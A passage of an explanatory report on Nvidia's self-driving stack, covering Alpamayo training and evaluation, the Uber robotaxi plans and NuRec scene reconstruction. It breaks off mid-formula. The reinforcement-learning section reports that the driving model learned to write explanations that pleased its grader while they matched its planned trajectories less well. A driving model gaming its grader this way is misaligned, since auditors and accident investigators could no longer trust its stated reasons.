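# Nvidia's Autonomous-Driving Compute Stack and Omniverse NuRec Simulation

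## The four functions of Nvidia's stack and the robotaxi plan

Nvidia, the American chip company whose processors train many of today's large AI models, also sells technology for self-driving cars. It sells carmakers and software firms computers for training a driving model, simulators for testing it, and chips for running it in the car. It also offers a complete set of driving software, but it doesn't build cars or run a taxi service. The industry calls such a set of products a stack. One part of Nvidia's stack, Omniverse NuRec, turns recordings of real drives into 3D scenes so that developers can test a driving model on variations of those drives. In All-In's *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026), a podcast interview, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said the company's "physical AI" business, which covers robots and other machines as well as cars, was close to $10 billion a year.

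Much of the automotive part aims at Level 4, the second-highest level on the usual scale of driving automation. A Level 4 car drives itself within stated limits of place and conditions, without a human ready to take over. GamesBeat's *Four major car makers adopt Nvidia Drive Hyperion for high-automation self-driving cars* gives a geofenced area, a zone with a digital boundary, as a typical limit. A Level 3 car still needs someone behind the wheel to take over on request.

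Engineers call those limits the operational design domain, which covers the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times for which they designed the system. A company can widen the domain district by district, but good driving in central Phoenix on a dry afternoon is weak evidence that the system will drive well in Munich on a wet night. A claim that a robotaxi is safe therefore means little unless it specifies where and when. Another common term is the ego vehicle, the car that the driving system under test controls.

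### From a double-parked van to a software update

In a video that NVIDIA (2026) showed during its GTC keynote on 16 March, a car explains aloud that it is going around a double-parked vehicle in its lane. Suppose a harder case in which, as the car pulls out, a courier carrying a large box steps into the road from in front of the double-parked vehicle while a cyclist approaches from the opposite direction.

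The first time this happens, a person is driving a car equipped with cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The driver brakes, lets the cyclist through and waits for the courier. The log now holds about twenty seconds of images, laser measurements and the car's path. It records only one outcome, so nobody can tell from it what would have happened if the driver had braked half a second later.

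The developer next trains a neural network on Nvidia's DGX machines in a data centre. The developer adds the clip to a large collection of others and adjusts the network until its planned trajectory (the car's positions over the next few seconds) is close to what good drivers did. Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of open driving models, also outputs a written reason for each manoeuvre. But one clip of a courier has almost no effect on training among hours of uneventful driving, and even a firm with a big fleet will have few recordings of this exact situation.

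So the developer makes more of them. NuRec reconstructs the street as a 3D scene, and Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models that generate and alter video, supplies the same street at dusk or in rain. In NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, a company post of September 2026, the stated aim is to turn thousands of recorded corner cases into millions of combinations of behaviour, traffic, weather, lighting and sensor conditions. (Those millions are not millions of independent tests. Every variant of the van scene shares one street and one van.)

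In closed-loop simulation, the model drives the car. It receives rendered camera images and plans a trajectory. The simulator moves the ego vehicle a short distance along that trajectory, renders what the cameras would see from the new position, and returns those images to the model. Nvidia's open tool for this is AlpaSim. If the model edges out too far, it has to continue driving from that position. Comparing its plan with the old recording would not test this. After the drive, a person or program evaluates it on criteria such as whether the car touched anyone, how much room it left the cyclist, and whether it braked so hard that a following car would have hit it. The developer compares the new version of the model with the old one on these criteria and adds the failures to the training data.

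A version that passes must still fit on the car's computer, so the developer may first train a smaller model to imitate the large one. The developer then sends the model to the fleet as a software update, and the cameras start filming real couriers again. Nvidia says Uber is building a system for this last step, on top of Cosmos, that searches fleet recordings for rare scenarios. The two companies call it a robotaxi AI data factory.

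### Three computers, four functions

Huang counts this chain as three computers. In the March keynote, he listed one for training, one for simulation and synthetic data (artificial recordings for training), and one in the robot. The September post also lists three, but calls the middle one the "simulation and validation computer". On the web page for Halos, its safety programme, NVIDIA (2025) lists training, simulation and deployment. Outside analysts have adopted the same count, as in Counterpoint Research's *In Physical AI Era, NVIDIA Redefines Autonomous Driving* (2026).

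Huang did not say "four" on any of these occasions. He came closest in the All-In interview, released three days after the keynote. Early on he counted three computers and described the second as the machine for evaluating a model, inside a "virtual gym" that obeys the laws of physics. About 35 minutes later he said that Nvidia had built "all three computers" but then named four: training, simulation, evaluation and car. The version on the news site ChainCatcher has the same mismatch, so it is probably not a transcription error. Most likely he was using "simulation" and "evaluation" as two names for one machine, since he had already said it did both jobs.

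NVIDIA's stack has four functions: training, simulation, evaluation and driving in the car. It has only three kinds of hardware, because simulation and validation run on the same RTX PRO servers. Evaluation counts as a separate function from simulation because either can fail while the other works. In the van example, if the reconstruction smears the courier's outline, the model may brake late for a reason that would never occur on a real street, and careful scoring can't correct that. If the scene is flawless but the score counts only collisions, driving past ten centimetres from the courier's elbow is scored as a success. A buyer who hears that a model "passed in simulation" needs to ask about both the simulation and the scoring.

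Nvidia's automotive business also uses a different division, the "five-layer cake". Counterpoint Research describes it as a refinement of the three computers that arranges open models, hardware and tools to cover everything from development to delivery. In the GTC keynote, Huang used the same term for a very different set of five layers, which covers AI as a whole and has land and power at the bottom and applications on top.

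### The plan with Uber

The most ambitious announced use of the whole stack is a fleet on Uber's network. The two companies announced their partnership in October 2025 (The Robot Report, *NVIDIA partners with Uber to deploy AVs starting in 2027*, 2025). In a press release on the day of the GTC keynote, NVIDIA (2026) promised a start in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027 and a fleet in 28 cities on four continents by 2028. The cars are to run entirely on DRIVE AV, Nvidia's driving software, on top of Hyperion, its reference design for a car's computers and sensors.

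Sriram (2026), in *Uber, Nvidia plan robotaxi rollout in 28 cities starting next year*, reports that the rollout is planned for cities in North America, Europe, Australia and Asia. Under the plan, cars first collect data to train the system on each city's conditions. Operators then supervise the cars in service, and fully driverless Level 4 operation comes last.

The rollout begins with data collection, and in the next step a human operator is still responsible for the car, so the 2027 date is a weaker commitment than it sounds. Nvidia wrote that its robotaxis will "launch" in California in the first half of that year, which suggests passengers, but the announcement doesn't commit either company to driverless cars in Los Angeles by June 2027. Only the 2028 date plausibly covers driverless service, and "across 28 cities" doesn't specify how many of those cities will have reached the last stage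 by then.

The wording had also changed by September. In March, the 28-city plan was for a fleet that runs entirely on Nvidia's software. In its September post, Nvidia writes that Uber is scaling its fleet of Hyperion vehicles "with plans to reach 28 cities by 2028", and lists fourteen partners, most of which bring their own software. This may be loose drafting, but under the September wording Uber could reach 28 cities with very few cars running Nvidia's driving software.

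As of early December 2026, the California launch had not yet happened, and neither company had published which stage, if any, the DRIVE AV fleet had entered. Uber's robotaxi news that autumn concerned other fleets. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported that Uber customers there began getting driverless rides on 2 December from Motional, which Hyundai owns. In September, Nvidia's link with Motional amounted to an intention to "explore expanded collaboration".

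The other fleet is easier to mistake for Nvidia's because its cars carry Nvidia's Thor chip. Moon (2026), in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, reports that the cars, made by the electric-vehicle maker Lucid, run on driving software from Nuro, a Californian start-up, and began driverless tests in the Bay Area in late November. According to Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, Nuro had tested them with safety operators around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston since December 2025. It also ran large-scale simulations and practised without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, where the tests included pedestrian encounters and cars that ignored right of way. Driverless tests on public roads then began in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Uber's employees are to ride next, and the opening to paying customers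 has slipped to the first quarter of 2027.

Nuro took about eleven months to go from its first supervised drives in this car to its first driverless ones. At the same pace, a fleet that began supervised driving in January 2027 would begin driverless drives in December. One case is weak evidence, and Nvidia may well have test cars on the road already, but Nuro's timeline suggests that the first half of 2027 is early for Level 4 rides on DRIVE AV.

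### Whose software drives the cars

Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA Advances Frontier of Level 4 Autonomous Driving* reports that Nvidia has opened the top layer of its platform to outside developers, which is why so many of Uber's partners can use Nvidia hardware without Nvidia's driving software. Wayve, Pony.ai and Nuro are among the firms that can put their own software there. Together with Nvidia's September list, this divides the fourteen partners as follows.

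| Partner on Uber's network | Driving software | Nvidia technology in use or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz (new S-Class) | Nvidia's DRIVE AV | Hyperion, Alpamayo models and simulation tools |
| Lucid with Nuro | Nuro's | Thor chip |
| Nissan with Wayve | Wayve's | Hyperion |
| Stellantis with Wayve | Wayve's | Hyperion |
| Autobrains | its own | Hyperion |
| Pony.ai, WeRide | their own | Hyperion and Thor |
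| Waabi | its own | Thor |
| Momenta | its own | DRIVE AGX computer and its operating system |
| May Mobility | its own | DRIVE platform |
| Zoox | its own | in-car computing, training and simulation |
| Avride | its own | platform open to its software |

Mercedes-Benz is the only one of the fourteen for which Nvidia names its own software as the software that drives the Uber car. Lucid's robotaxis for Uber use Nuro's software, though Counterpoint Research reports that other forthcoming Lucid models will take Nvidia's full set. A "Hyperion-powered" car may also run driving software written by another company. In a release of 1 June, NVIDIA (2026) used that label for a planned robotaxi programme in Munich that uses Autobrains' own software.

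Another Nvidia label, "Level-4-ready", describes a car whose computers and sensors could support Level 4 once suitable software, tests and permits exist. In the keynote, Huang announced BYD, Hyundai, Nissan and Geely as new partners for the "robotaxi ready" platform and said that together they build 18 million cars a year. That figure is their total output, and he did not say how many of those cars will carry Hyperion.

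A new product name has appeared since October. Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, writes that carmakers can pair Hyperion with their own code or with Nvidia's "Alpamayo Stack" driving software, which fills the role DRIVE AV used to have. *英伟达推出自动驾驶安全评估框架* (2026), a report on the same announcements by the Chinese news outlet 界面, says that Volvo and the European ride-hailing company Bolt chose the Alpamayo software stack. Because Nvidia still wrote "DRIVE AV" in June and September, the natural guess is that the product was renamed. However, neither report equates the two products, and Nvidia has not publicly said that one replaces the other, so the Alpamayo Stack could also be a successor with different contents. Either way, the Alpamayo Stack is a product for driving a car, whereas the Alpamayo models are open networks that any developer can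 download and adapt.

Bolt's timetable resembles Uber's. 界面 reports that Bolt wants to put at least 25,000 Level-4-capable Lucid cars on European roads. The first step is data collection in Madrid from 2027, once regulators agree. Potter noted in October that none of the European projects was yet a full commercial service.

### Does every major robotaxi programme use Nvidia?

In the September post, Nvidia claims that every major robotaxi programme operating at commercial scale runs on its stack, which it defines as training, simulation, in-vehicle computing "or a combination of the three". The claim therefore includes companies that buy only data-centre processors from Nvidia.

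That definition is broad enough for the post to include Tesla, which trains its networks on Nvidia supercomputers. In the All-In interview, Huang also gave Tesla as his example of a customer that buys only the training computers. Those purchases are presumably large, but they give Nvidia no part in how a Tesla drives.

The post offers no evidence for Waymo, which is a serious gap because Sriram calls Waymo's service the most advanced commercial one, with driverless rides in cities including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Nvidia names more than two dozen companies, but not Waymo. When the All-In hosts asked Huang about Tesla and Waymo as possible closed rivals to his platform, he answered only about Tesla. Waymo may not train on Nvidia's chips, since its parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google, which designs its own AI chips. Nvidia's list also omits Baidu, which runs one of the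 largest robotaxi services in China. Either company may use Nvidia hardware, and a single kind of use would satisfy the claim, but Nvidia has not shown any for either.

The claim is credible for many smaller programmes, and the list behind it is specific. However, it measures Nvidia's sales reach rather than how well the company's own software drives. Assessing that would require a count of driverless trips on DRIVE AV, and the only robotaxi entry in the post that names DRIVE AV describes a Mercedes still in development.

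## Training the driving model in the data centre

A developer who wants more from Nvidia than training computers can start from Alpamayo. Nvidia has described Alpamayo's training in some detail, mostly in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the technical paper on a model it later renamed Alpamayo 1.

Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and output driving actions. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nvidia's servers for this job, called DGX, typically hold eight of its processors each. In the last stage of training, the servers run the driving model, use a second large model to grade its answers, and then update the driving model. This is too much work for one server, so Nvidia's training software spreads the tasks over several linked servers.

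### Choosing and labelling the clips

For *Alpamayo-R1*, Nvidia drew on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, but most of those hours add little. The researchers trained a small model on increasing numbers of video segments while keeping the number of training steps constant. Going from 100,000 segments to 500,000 cut the error in predicting the driver's path by 13.4%, and going to 2 million raised the total reduction only to 14.0%. A larger model might have gained more from the extra data, but the result suggests that choosing clips well matters more than collecting another million ordinary ones.

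The researchers therefore looked for clips in which the driver makes a decision. They used simple rules to search the logs for drivers reacting to something, such as a braking car or a red light, and drivers preparing a manoeuvre, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes. When the driver reacts, the labelled moment is usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes. In the double-parked van example, that is just before the driver brakes, when the courier is already visible.

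An annotator who has watched the whole clip may explain the car's braking by something that had not yet come into view. A model trained on such labels learns to name causes that are absent from its input. Nvidia's human annotators therefore work in two passes. They first watch only the two seconds before the labelled moment and list what could matter, such as a van, a courier or a cyclist. Then they watch the next six seconds, discard clips with illegal or unsafe driving, and pick at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of fifteen. Finally, they write a short explanation that links the decision to causes on their first list. Nvidia calls the result a Chain of Causation. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10 to 20% of them again.

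People verify only about a tenth of the labels. For the rest, the researchers used large general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which received the video along with the car's speed and manoeuvres. On 2,000 test samples, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for valid cause and effect than free-form explanations did. GPT-5 also did the grading, and a model may favour its own kind of answer. The researchers found 92% agreement between its grades and human ones, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

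Researchers can also use a model's mistakes to find useful training clips. In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran a partly trained Nvidia model over its training clips twice. In the first run, the model generated meta-actions (short manoeuvre labels such as "decelerate" or "left lane change") and then planned a trajectory. In the second, the researchers supplied the correct meta-actions. They kept a clip if the correct labels improved the trajectory and the first trajectory had missed by more than half a metre. A larger model then wrote an explanation of what was wrong with the first plan.

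The paper calls this filtering crucial, but its results are mixed. Compared with writing explanations for every clip, filtering lowered the error of the best of six planned trajectories by 1.5% but raised the average error of the six by 2.7%. It clearly reduced computing time, because the resulting model wrote out its reasoning in 22% of scenes instead of 67%.

### From camera images to a trajectory

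Training starts with a network that has already learned to answer questions about images. This network, called the backbone, is the largest part of an Alpamayo model. The *Alpamayo-R1* backbone is Cosmos-Reason, which Nvidia had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about physical scenes, 24,700 of them about driving videos. For the driving model, the researchers added 100,000 examples that mark the important objects and explain the next action. This preparation helped a little, as the 7-billion-parameter version scored 66.2% on LingoQA, a public test of questions about driving scenes, against 62.2% for the best general-purpose model of similar size tested.

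The next stage teaches the network to drive along a path. Recorded positions are noisy, so the model predicts two other quantities for each tenth of a second: the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is how sharply the path bends. A simple vehicle model converts them into speed v and heading θ, and from those into positions:

v(next) = v + a × 0.1

θ(next) = θ + κ × v × 0.1 + ½ × κ × a × 0.1²

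A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared slows to 9.7 metres per second after one 0.1-second step. Sixty-four steps make a plan of 6.4 seconds. The conversion rules out some impossible plans, such as a car sliding sideways into the next lane.

During training, the backbone learns to write each plan as 128 tokens, one after another, in the same way that a language model writes words. A smaller network called the action expert learns to produce the same plan by a faster method, flow matching. The researchers mix the correct sequence of controls a with random noise ε in varying proportions,

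x = t × a + (1 − t) × ε,

and train the action expert to predict the direction from noise to answer, a − ε. When the model later has to plan, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. If the right acceleration is −3 and the noise happens to be +1, the direction is −4, and ten steps of 0.1 lead from +1 to −3. A different random start can lead to a different plan, such as going around the van instead of waiting behind it, so the model can offer several.

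Nvidia compared flow matching with a model that generated trajectory tokens one by one. Flow matching raised the share of plans with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%. It also takes under 9 milliseconds, compared with 222 milliseconds to generate the full sequence of tokens.

The researchers then trained the model on 700,000 video segments with Chain of Causation labels, so that it writes an explanation of its driving decision before it writes the trajectory.

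### Measuring error against a recording

To find out whether the explanations improve the driving, the researchers compared planned trajectories with what human drivers did. This is open-loop evaluation, in which the plan never moves the car and so never changes what happens next. The usual measure is the minimum average displacement error, or minADE. The model proposes several trajectories k, each with T positions, and

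minADE = min over k of (1/T) × sum over t of |predicted position(k,t) − recorded position(t)|.

The evaluator averages each trajectory's distance from the recorded one and keeps the lowest average. Nvidia normally uses six trajectories, but this example uses two. Suppose the courier is standing 10 metres ahead and the recorded driver stops a metre short. The figures below give the position of the front bumper.

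| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 5 m | 8 m | 9 m | |
| Plan A | 5 m | 8.3 m | 10.2 m | (0 + 0.3 + 1.2) / 3 = 0.5 m |
| Plan B | 4 m | 5 m | 5 m | (1 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 2.7 m |

The minADE is 0.5 metres, which is a good score, but it comes from the plan that hits the courier. Plan B, which stops with five metres to spare, does not affect the score.

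### How much the reasoning data helps

By this measure, the explanations in *Alpamayo-R1* improve results modestly on ordinary clips and more on hard clips. All the models below had extra training on the same clips, but they differ in what they learned to output before the trajectory. The last two rows show models that also received the planned route.

| Model size and test | Trajectory only | With meta-actions | With written reasoning |
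|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| 3 billion, ordinary | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| 0.5 billion, ordinary, with route | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| 0.5 billion, hard, with route | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

Reasoning cut the error on the hard clips by about 13%, and the meta-actions alone accounted for half of that reduction. Peng and colleagues found a slightly larger total reduction of 17.6%, from 0.928 to 0.765 metres, on a different internal test set.

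Nvidia also reported a much larger improvement in its September post on robotaxis, where it wrote that meta-action and reasoning data had reduced a model's minADE by 43%, from 2.08 to 1.18. Nvidia describes the test only as "challenging" and doesn't give the test set, the baseline model, the number of trajectories or the length of the plan. The two figures don't match any result in *Alpamayo-R1* or *Counterfactual VLA*. The baseline error of 2.08 is also more than twice that of the trajectory-only models in either paper, so either the test was much harder or the baseline was much weaker.

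Alpamayo 1 scores 1.22 metres on a set of hard clips from Nvidia's public dataset, which is close to 1.18, so the September figure may come from a related test, though this is a guess. Until Nvidia identifies the comparison, the 2 to 18% range in the two papers is the better estimate of what reasoning data adds.

### Reinforcement learning

Supervised training teaches the model to continue correct examples, but on the road it has to continue from its own output, and more labels don't fix this mismatch. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the model described objects that weren't there and planned movements that contradicted its own text. In one case the model wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but the trajectory it planned stopped halfway and never moved off again.

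Nvidia tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the better ones are rewarded. For each scene, the model writes several explanations, each paired with a trajectory, and each pair receives a reward. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the scene's average reward from each reward to get an advantage, so rewards of 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1, 0 and +1. The paper's formula turns these into weights of about 9%, 24% and 67% (if its sharpness setting is 1), and training makes the highly weighted answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its supervised version.

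The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model compares the driving model's explanation with the reference label and grades it from 0 to 5. A rule-based program translates the trajectory into meta-actions, extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text, and gives 1 if the two match in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. The third part penalises distance from the human trajectory, collisions and jerky motion. Because this process takes a lot of compute, the researchers concentrated on scenes where the driving model gave high probability to answers that earned low rewards, and mixed in a similar number of random scenes.

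They tested the parts on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The error in this table is for the model's most likely trajectory rather than the best of six, so it is higher than the figures above.

| Training | Error | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Text matches trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
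| + consistency reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row is the most instructive. Rewarding good explanations made the explanations better and their agreement with the driving worse. The model had learned to write what the grader wanted, and since the grader mostly compares text with text, nothing in that reward required the car to follow. (The paper says it evaluated these models on "the full CoC dataset", so it's unclear whether the test included clips from training.)

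### Why a low error doesn't establish safe driving

The same table shows that the error is only loosely tied to safety. When the researchers added the safety reward, close encounters fell by 40% but the error rose by two centimetres, so selecting by error alone would have favoured the model with more close encounters.

Averaging can hide serious mistakes. A fatal one may last half a second and measure less than a metre, and a test set contains thousands of uneventful clips in which almost any plan scores well. Taking the minimum also makes the model look better than it is, because the evaluator can compare six trajectories with the recording and choose the best, while the car has to choose without it. In *Counterfactual VLA*, the trajectory-only model had a best-of-six error (minADE) of 0.93 metres and an average error of 1.83 metres. *Counterfactual VLA* also reports how often planned trajectories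 would hit another road user or leave the road. One of its two best models had a minADE of 0.68 metres, but 1.7% of its trajectories ran into another road user's recorded path within five seconds and 5.9% crossed the road boundary. The minADE doesn't show these failures, whose rates would be terrible for a finished car, although a real vehicle would have further checks on such plans.

A recording also contains only one of the many reasonable ways to drive. A model that waits behind the van when the human went around it gets a large error even though it drove well. Open-loop evaluation can't show whether a small drift to the left at one moment leads to a larger one at the next. *Alpamayo-R1* treats it as well established that good open-loop results don't reliably carry over to closed-loop driving. For example, in its comparison of decoding methods, flow matching lowered minADE by only 5%,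 but the model drove about twice as far between at-fault incidents in simulation.

A high minADE is still a useful warning, and the measure takes little enough compute to run on every new version. Developers can use it to reject bad models, but not to show that the remaining ones are safe.

### Does the written reason steer the car?

Nvidia also promotes the written explanations for use beyond training. Its *LLM Info*, an August 2026 overview of the model family, says the explanations make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". This is true only if they describe the actual reasons for the car's actions.

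The consistency score of 0.83 is weaker evidence than it looks. In about one case in six, the trajectory didn't match the text or the program couldn't find a decision in it. The researchers had also trained the model on what appears to be the same check, so some of the rise from 0.62 may come from wording that is easier to match. The score also doesn't show that the text caused the car's actions. If the text reads "yield to the courier" and the car brakes, the text may have caused the braking, or the image of the courier may have caused both the text and the braking. Either is possible because the action expert has access to the text and to the backbone's internal representation of the images.

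The way to separate these is to change the text and leave the images alone. Peng and colleagues did this with meta-actions. When they replaced the model's own meta-actions with correct ones, minADE fell from 0.84 to 0.48 metres, so the trajectory clearly does depend on those few words. (By coincidence this is also a 43% fall, but it comes from handing the model part of the answer.)

Longer explanations have a smaller and less dependable effect. The model in *Counterfactual VLA* learned to identify hard scenes and write out its reasoning only in those, and it had an error of 0.765 metres. Blocking the reasoning raised the error slightly, to 0.790 metres, and forcing the model to reason in every scene raised it to 0.932. So the text does influence the trajectory, sometimes for the worse, although a model trained this way was bound to do badly when made to reason everywhere.

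Another control suggests that about two thirds of the improvement attributed to reasoning came from extra training on hard clips, and one third from learning to reason about them. Retraining the earlier model on the same hard clips without the explanations reduced its error from 0.841 to 0.791. Including the explanations reduced it to 0.765.

None of these experiments shows that a particular explanation names the true cause. For the van scene, a direct test would be to delete the courier from the text, leave her in the images, and see whether the car still brakes. If it did, the car could respond to the courier even when the text omitted her, but an accident investigator couldn't rely on the log to explain why it braked. The body of *Alpamayo-R1* doesn't include such a test.

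Other researchers regard the mismatch as a general weakness of such models. *dVLM-AD* (2025) lists inconsistency between reasoning and action as one of two central problems. It uses a language model that doesn't write strictly from left to right, so the text and the planned action can influence each other. *DriveMA* (2026) argues that long explanations are an inefficient way to connect language with driving. It replaces them with one short meta-action and rewards the model when its trajectory matches the meta-action. This approach fits the results of Peng and colleagues, but it removes most of the explanation that an auditor would want to read.

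For now, the traces are best used for debugging. If an explanation leaves out the courier, the clip is worth examining, but a mention of her doesn't prove that the car braked because of her.

### From Alpamayo 1 to a model for the car

Nvidia has developed the family quickly. The sizes below count the backbone and the action expert separately where Nvidia gives both.

| Model | Date | Parameters | What it added |
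|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | announced January 2026 | 8 + 2 billion | trajectory with written reasoning, from four cameras |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | weights 19 March 2026 | 8.2 + 2.3 billion | reinforcement learning, navigation instructions, varying numbers of cameras, answers to questions |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | weights 4 August 2026 | 32 + 2.3 billion | all-round view, meta-actions, locating objects in the image, labelling of new clips |
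| Alpamayo 2 Edge | technical post 10 November 2026 | 2-billion backbone | reasoning only when needed, operation in the car |

The release date and sizes for version 1.5 come from NVIDIA's model card (2026). The card for the largest model, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), reports a training set of about 115,000 hours of video, more than a billion images and 3.7 million reasoning traces. The two earlier models used 80,000 hours and 3 million traces.

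Alpamayo 2 Super's extra size and data barely improved its results in open-loop tests. On 1,434 hard clips, Nvidia reports a minADE of 1.22 metres for Alpamayo 1, 0.916 for version 1.5 and 0.911 for 2 Super. Version 1.5 cut the error by 25% with the same model size and amount of data as Alpamayo 1. Nvidia's figures don't separate the effect of its reinforcement learning from that of its newer backbone. 2 Super is more than three times as large as version 1.5 and was trained on 44% more video, but its error was only half a centimetre lower. It did better on language, with a LingoQA score of 79.2 against 74.2. On Nvidia's own benchmark for driving explanations it scored 0.433, up from 0.414, but the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

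A model as large as 2 Super can't drive a car directly. In Nvidia's test, it used about 72,000 of the roughly 80,000 megabytes of memory on a data-centre processor to plan one trajectory. It is mainly used as a teacher in distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* mentions two methods. With output supervision, the small model learns to reproduce the large model's trajectories and explanations. With feature supervision, it learns to match the large model's internal activations, which carry more information than the outputs.

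Distillation helps because a recording contains only one outcome, while a teacher model can supply several plausible ones, even for unlabelled clips. However, the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. Alpamayo's teachers learned partly from labels written by GPT-5 and similar models, so an error in those labels could pass to the teacher and then to the student before it reaches a car. Testing the student against its teacher wouldn't reveal such an error, because both would make it.

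Alpamayo 2 Edge is Nvidia's own small model for the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes it as built on the backbone of Cosmos 3 Edge, which was already small, so its size alone is not evidence that Nvidia distilled it from Alpamayo 2 Super. After the supervised stage, Nvidia trained it by reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation. Nvidia reports that this improved its driving in simulation by 48.9% over the best version trained without reinforcement learning.

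The reward for its explanations came from AlpaJudge, a grading model that Nvidia calibrated against human judgements. One version compares each explanation with a reference, and another needs no reference. Better grading should reduce the number of fluent but wrong explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that the car follows its explanations, since in the earlier experiment a higher grade came with lower consistency. Because 2 Edge skips the reasoning in routine driving to save time, a log of its explanations will have gaps. If the model mistakes a difficult scene for a routine one, the log may lack the explanation an investigator needs.

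### What Nvidia has released and what it keeps

Developers can download the weights (the trained parameters) and use them commercially, which NVIDIA stressed when it released 2 Super in August. The code is also open and includes tools for further supervised training, reinforcement learning and automatic labelling. With the weights and code, developers can adapt an Alpamayo model to a new fleet, inspect how it works or distil it.

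Nvidia hasn't released enough for others to repeat the original training. It keeps the 115,000 hours of video private, and its public driving dataset has 1,700 hours, about 1.5% as much. The public set includes about 2,000 human-verified reasoning labels, while the private set has 3.7 million traces. The body of *Alpamayo-R1* explains each training stage but doesn't give the weights of the reward terms or the amount of computing used. An outside team therefore can't check whether a test clip resembles something in the training data, or retrain the model without the reasoning labels to measure their effect.

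The public dataset's licence covers internal development of automated driving "using NVIDIA technology", forbids redistribution and expires twelve months after the first download.

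## How NuRec turns a recorded drive into a 3D scene

A closed-loop test of the double-parked van needs images from positions that no camera occupied. A simulator can render NuRec's 3D scenes from such positions, as camera images or lidar measurements. NVIDIA published the source code in October 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to its *Release Notes* (2026).

In 2020, researchers introduced neural radiance fields, which store a scene in a neural network. The network takes a position and a viewing direction and outputs the density and colour there. A renderer has to query it at many points along each pixel's line of sight, which made the method slow. In 2022, Nvidia released a much faster version, Instant-NGP, and announced the Neural Reconstruction Engine, which built simulated scenes from recorded drives. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*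 (2023) replaced the network with a large number of soft, coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids. This method could render complete outdoor scenes at 1080p (1920 × 1080 pixels) and at least 30 images a second. Nvidia adopted this representation, and Rubloff, in *Interview with Nick Schneider, Neural Reconstruction Manager at NVIDIA*, dates the unveiling of NuRec to the SIGGRAPH graphics conference in 2025. The old engine's initials, NRE, remained in the software's package names until October 2026.

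### Preparing the recording

Six cameras filming at 30 images a second for twenty seconds produce 3,600 images of the van scene. The cameras don't all take pictures at the same moment, and the lidar measures on its own schedule. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres during a tenth-of-a-second lidar revolution. Software that treated all the measurements from that revolution as simultaneous would put the back of the van in the wrong place.

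The developer therefore begins by converting the log to NCore, Nvidia's open format for multi-sensor recordings. According to Nvidia's project page for the format, NCore stores a recording as separate components. These include the poses (positions and orientations) of the car and its sensors, with timestamps in microseconds, the lens parameters of each camera, and the time, distance and intensity of each lidar ray. Other components hold the images, 3D boxes around road users, and masks for the parts of an image that show the car's own bodywork. Because the components are separate, a developer can correct a camera's calibration without rewriting the images. NCore also leaves out anything that software could compute from the rest, so two stored versions of the same quantity can't disagree.

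The next step adds labels that the sensors didn't record. According to NVIDIA's *Generate NuRec Auxiliary Data*, a neural network called Mask2Former assigns a class such as road, vehicle or sky to each pixel. The software then projects those classes onto the lidar points and records which cameras have each point in view. It can also estimate distances from the images, but this is off by default.

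NuRec also needs the 3D boxes, linked over time into tracks. Each track gives one road user's position and orientation throughout the clip. An automatic labeller usually produces the tracks, and the boxes jitter from frame to frame. If the courier's box is off by 20 centimetres in one frame, the software will model her in the wrong place in that frame and blur her outline.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, a guide written with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, recommends checking the data before reconstruction, since nobody can fix every error by hand. By default, NuRec also adjusts the camera poses and the tracks while it builds the scene. An optional mode in version 26.09 limits these corrections to 25 centimetres for the car's path and 10 centimetres for each camera's position, and to 3 degrees of rotation for both. These limits are sensible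 because an optimiser that can move the cameras freely may compensate for an error in the scene by shifting a camera instead of correcting the scene.

### Separating the street from what moves

NuRec divides the scene into layers. The background layer holds buildings, trees and other fixed objects, and the road has its own layer. Moving vehicles go into a layer for rigid objects, and pedestrians go into one for objects that change shape. The sky is an image on the inside of a distant cube. Nvidia has since added layers for traffic lights, for traffic cones, and for parked vehicles and other stationary objects with bounding boxes.

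For a rigid object such as a passing car, the software stores each ellipsoid's position μ relative to the car's box. The track supplies the box's rotation R(t) and position p(t) at time t, so the ellipsoid's position in the street is

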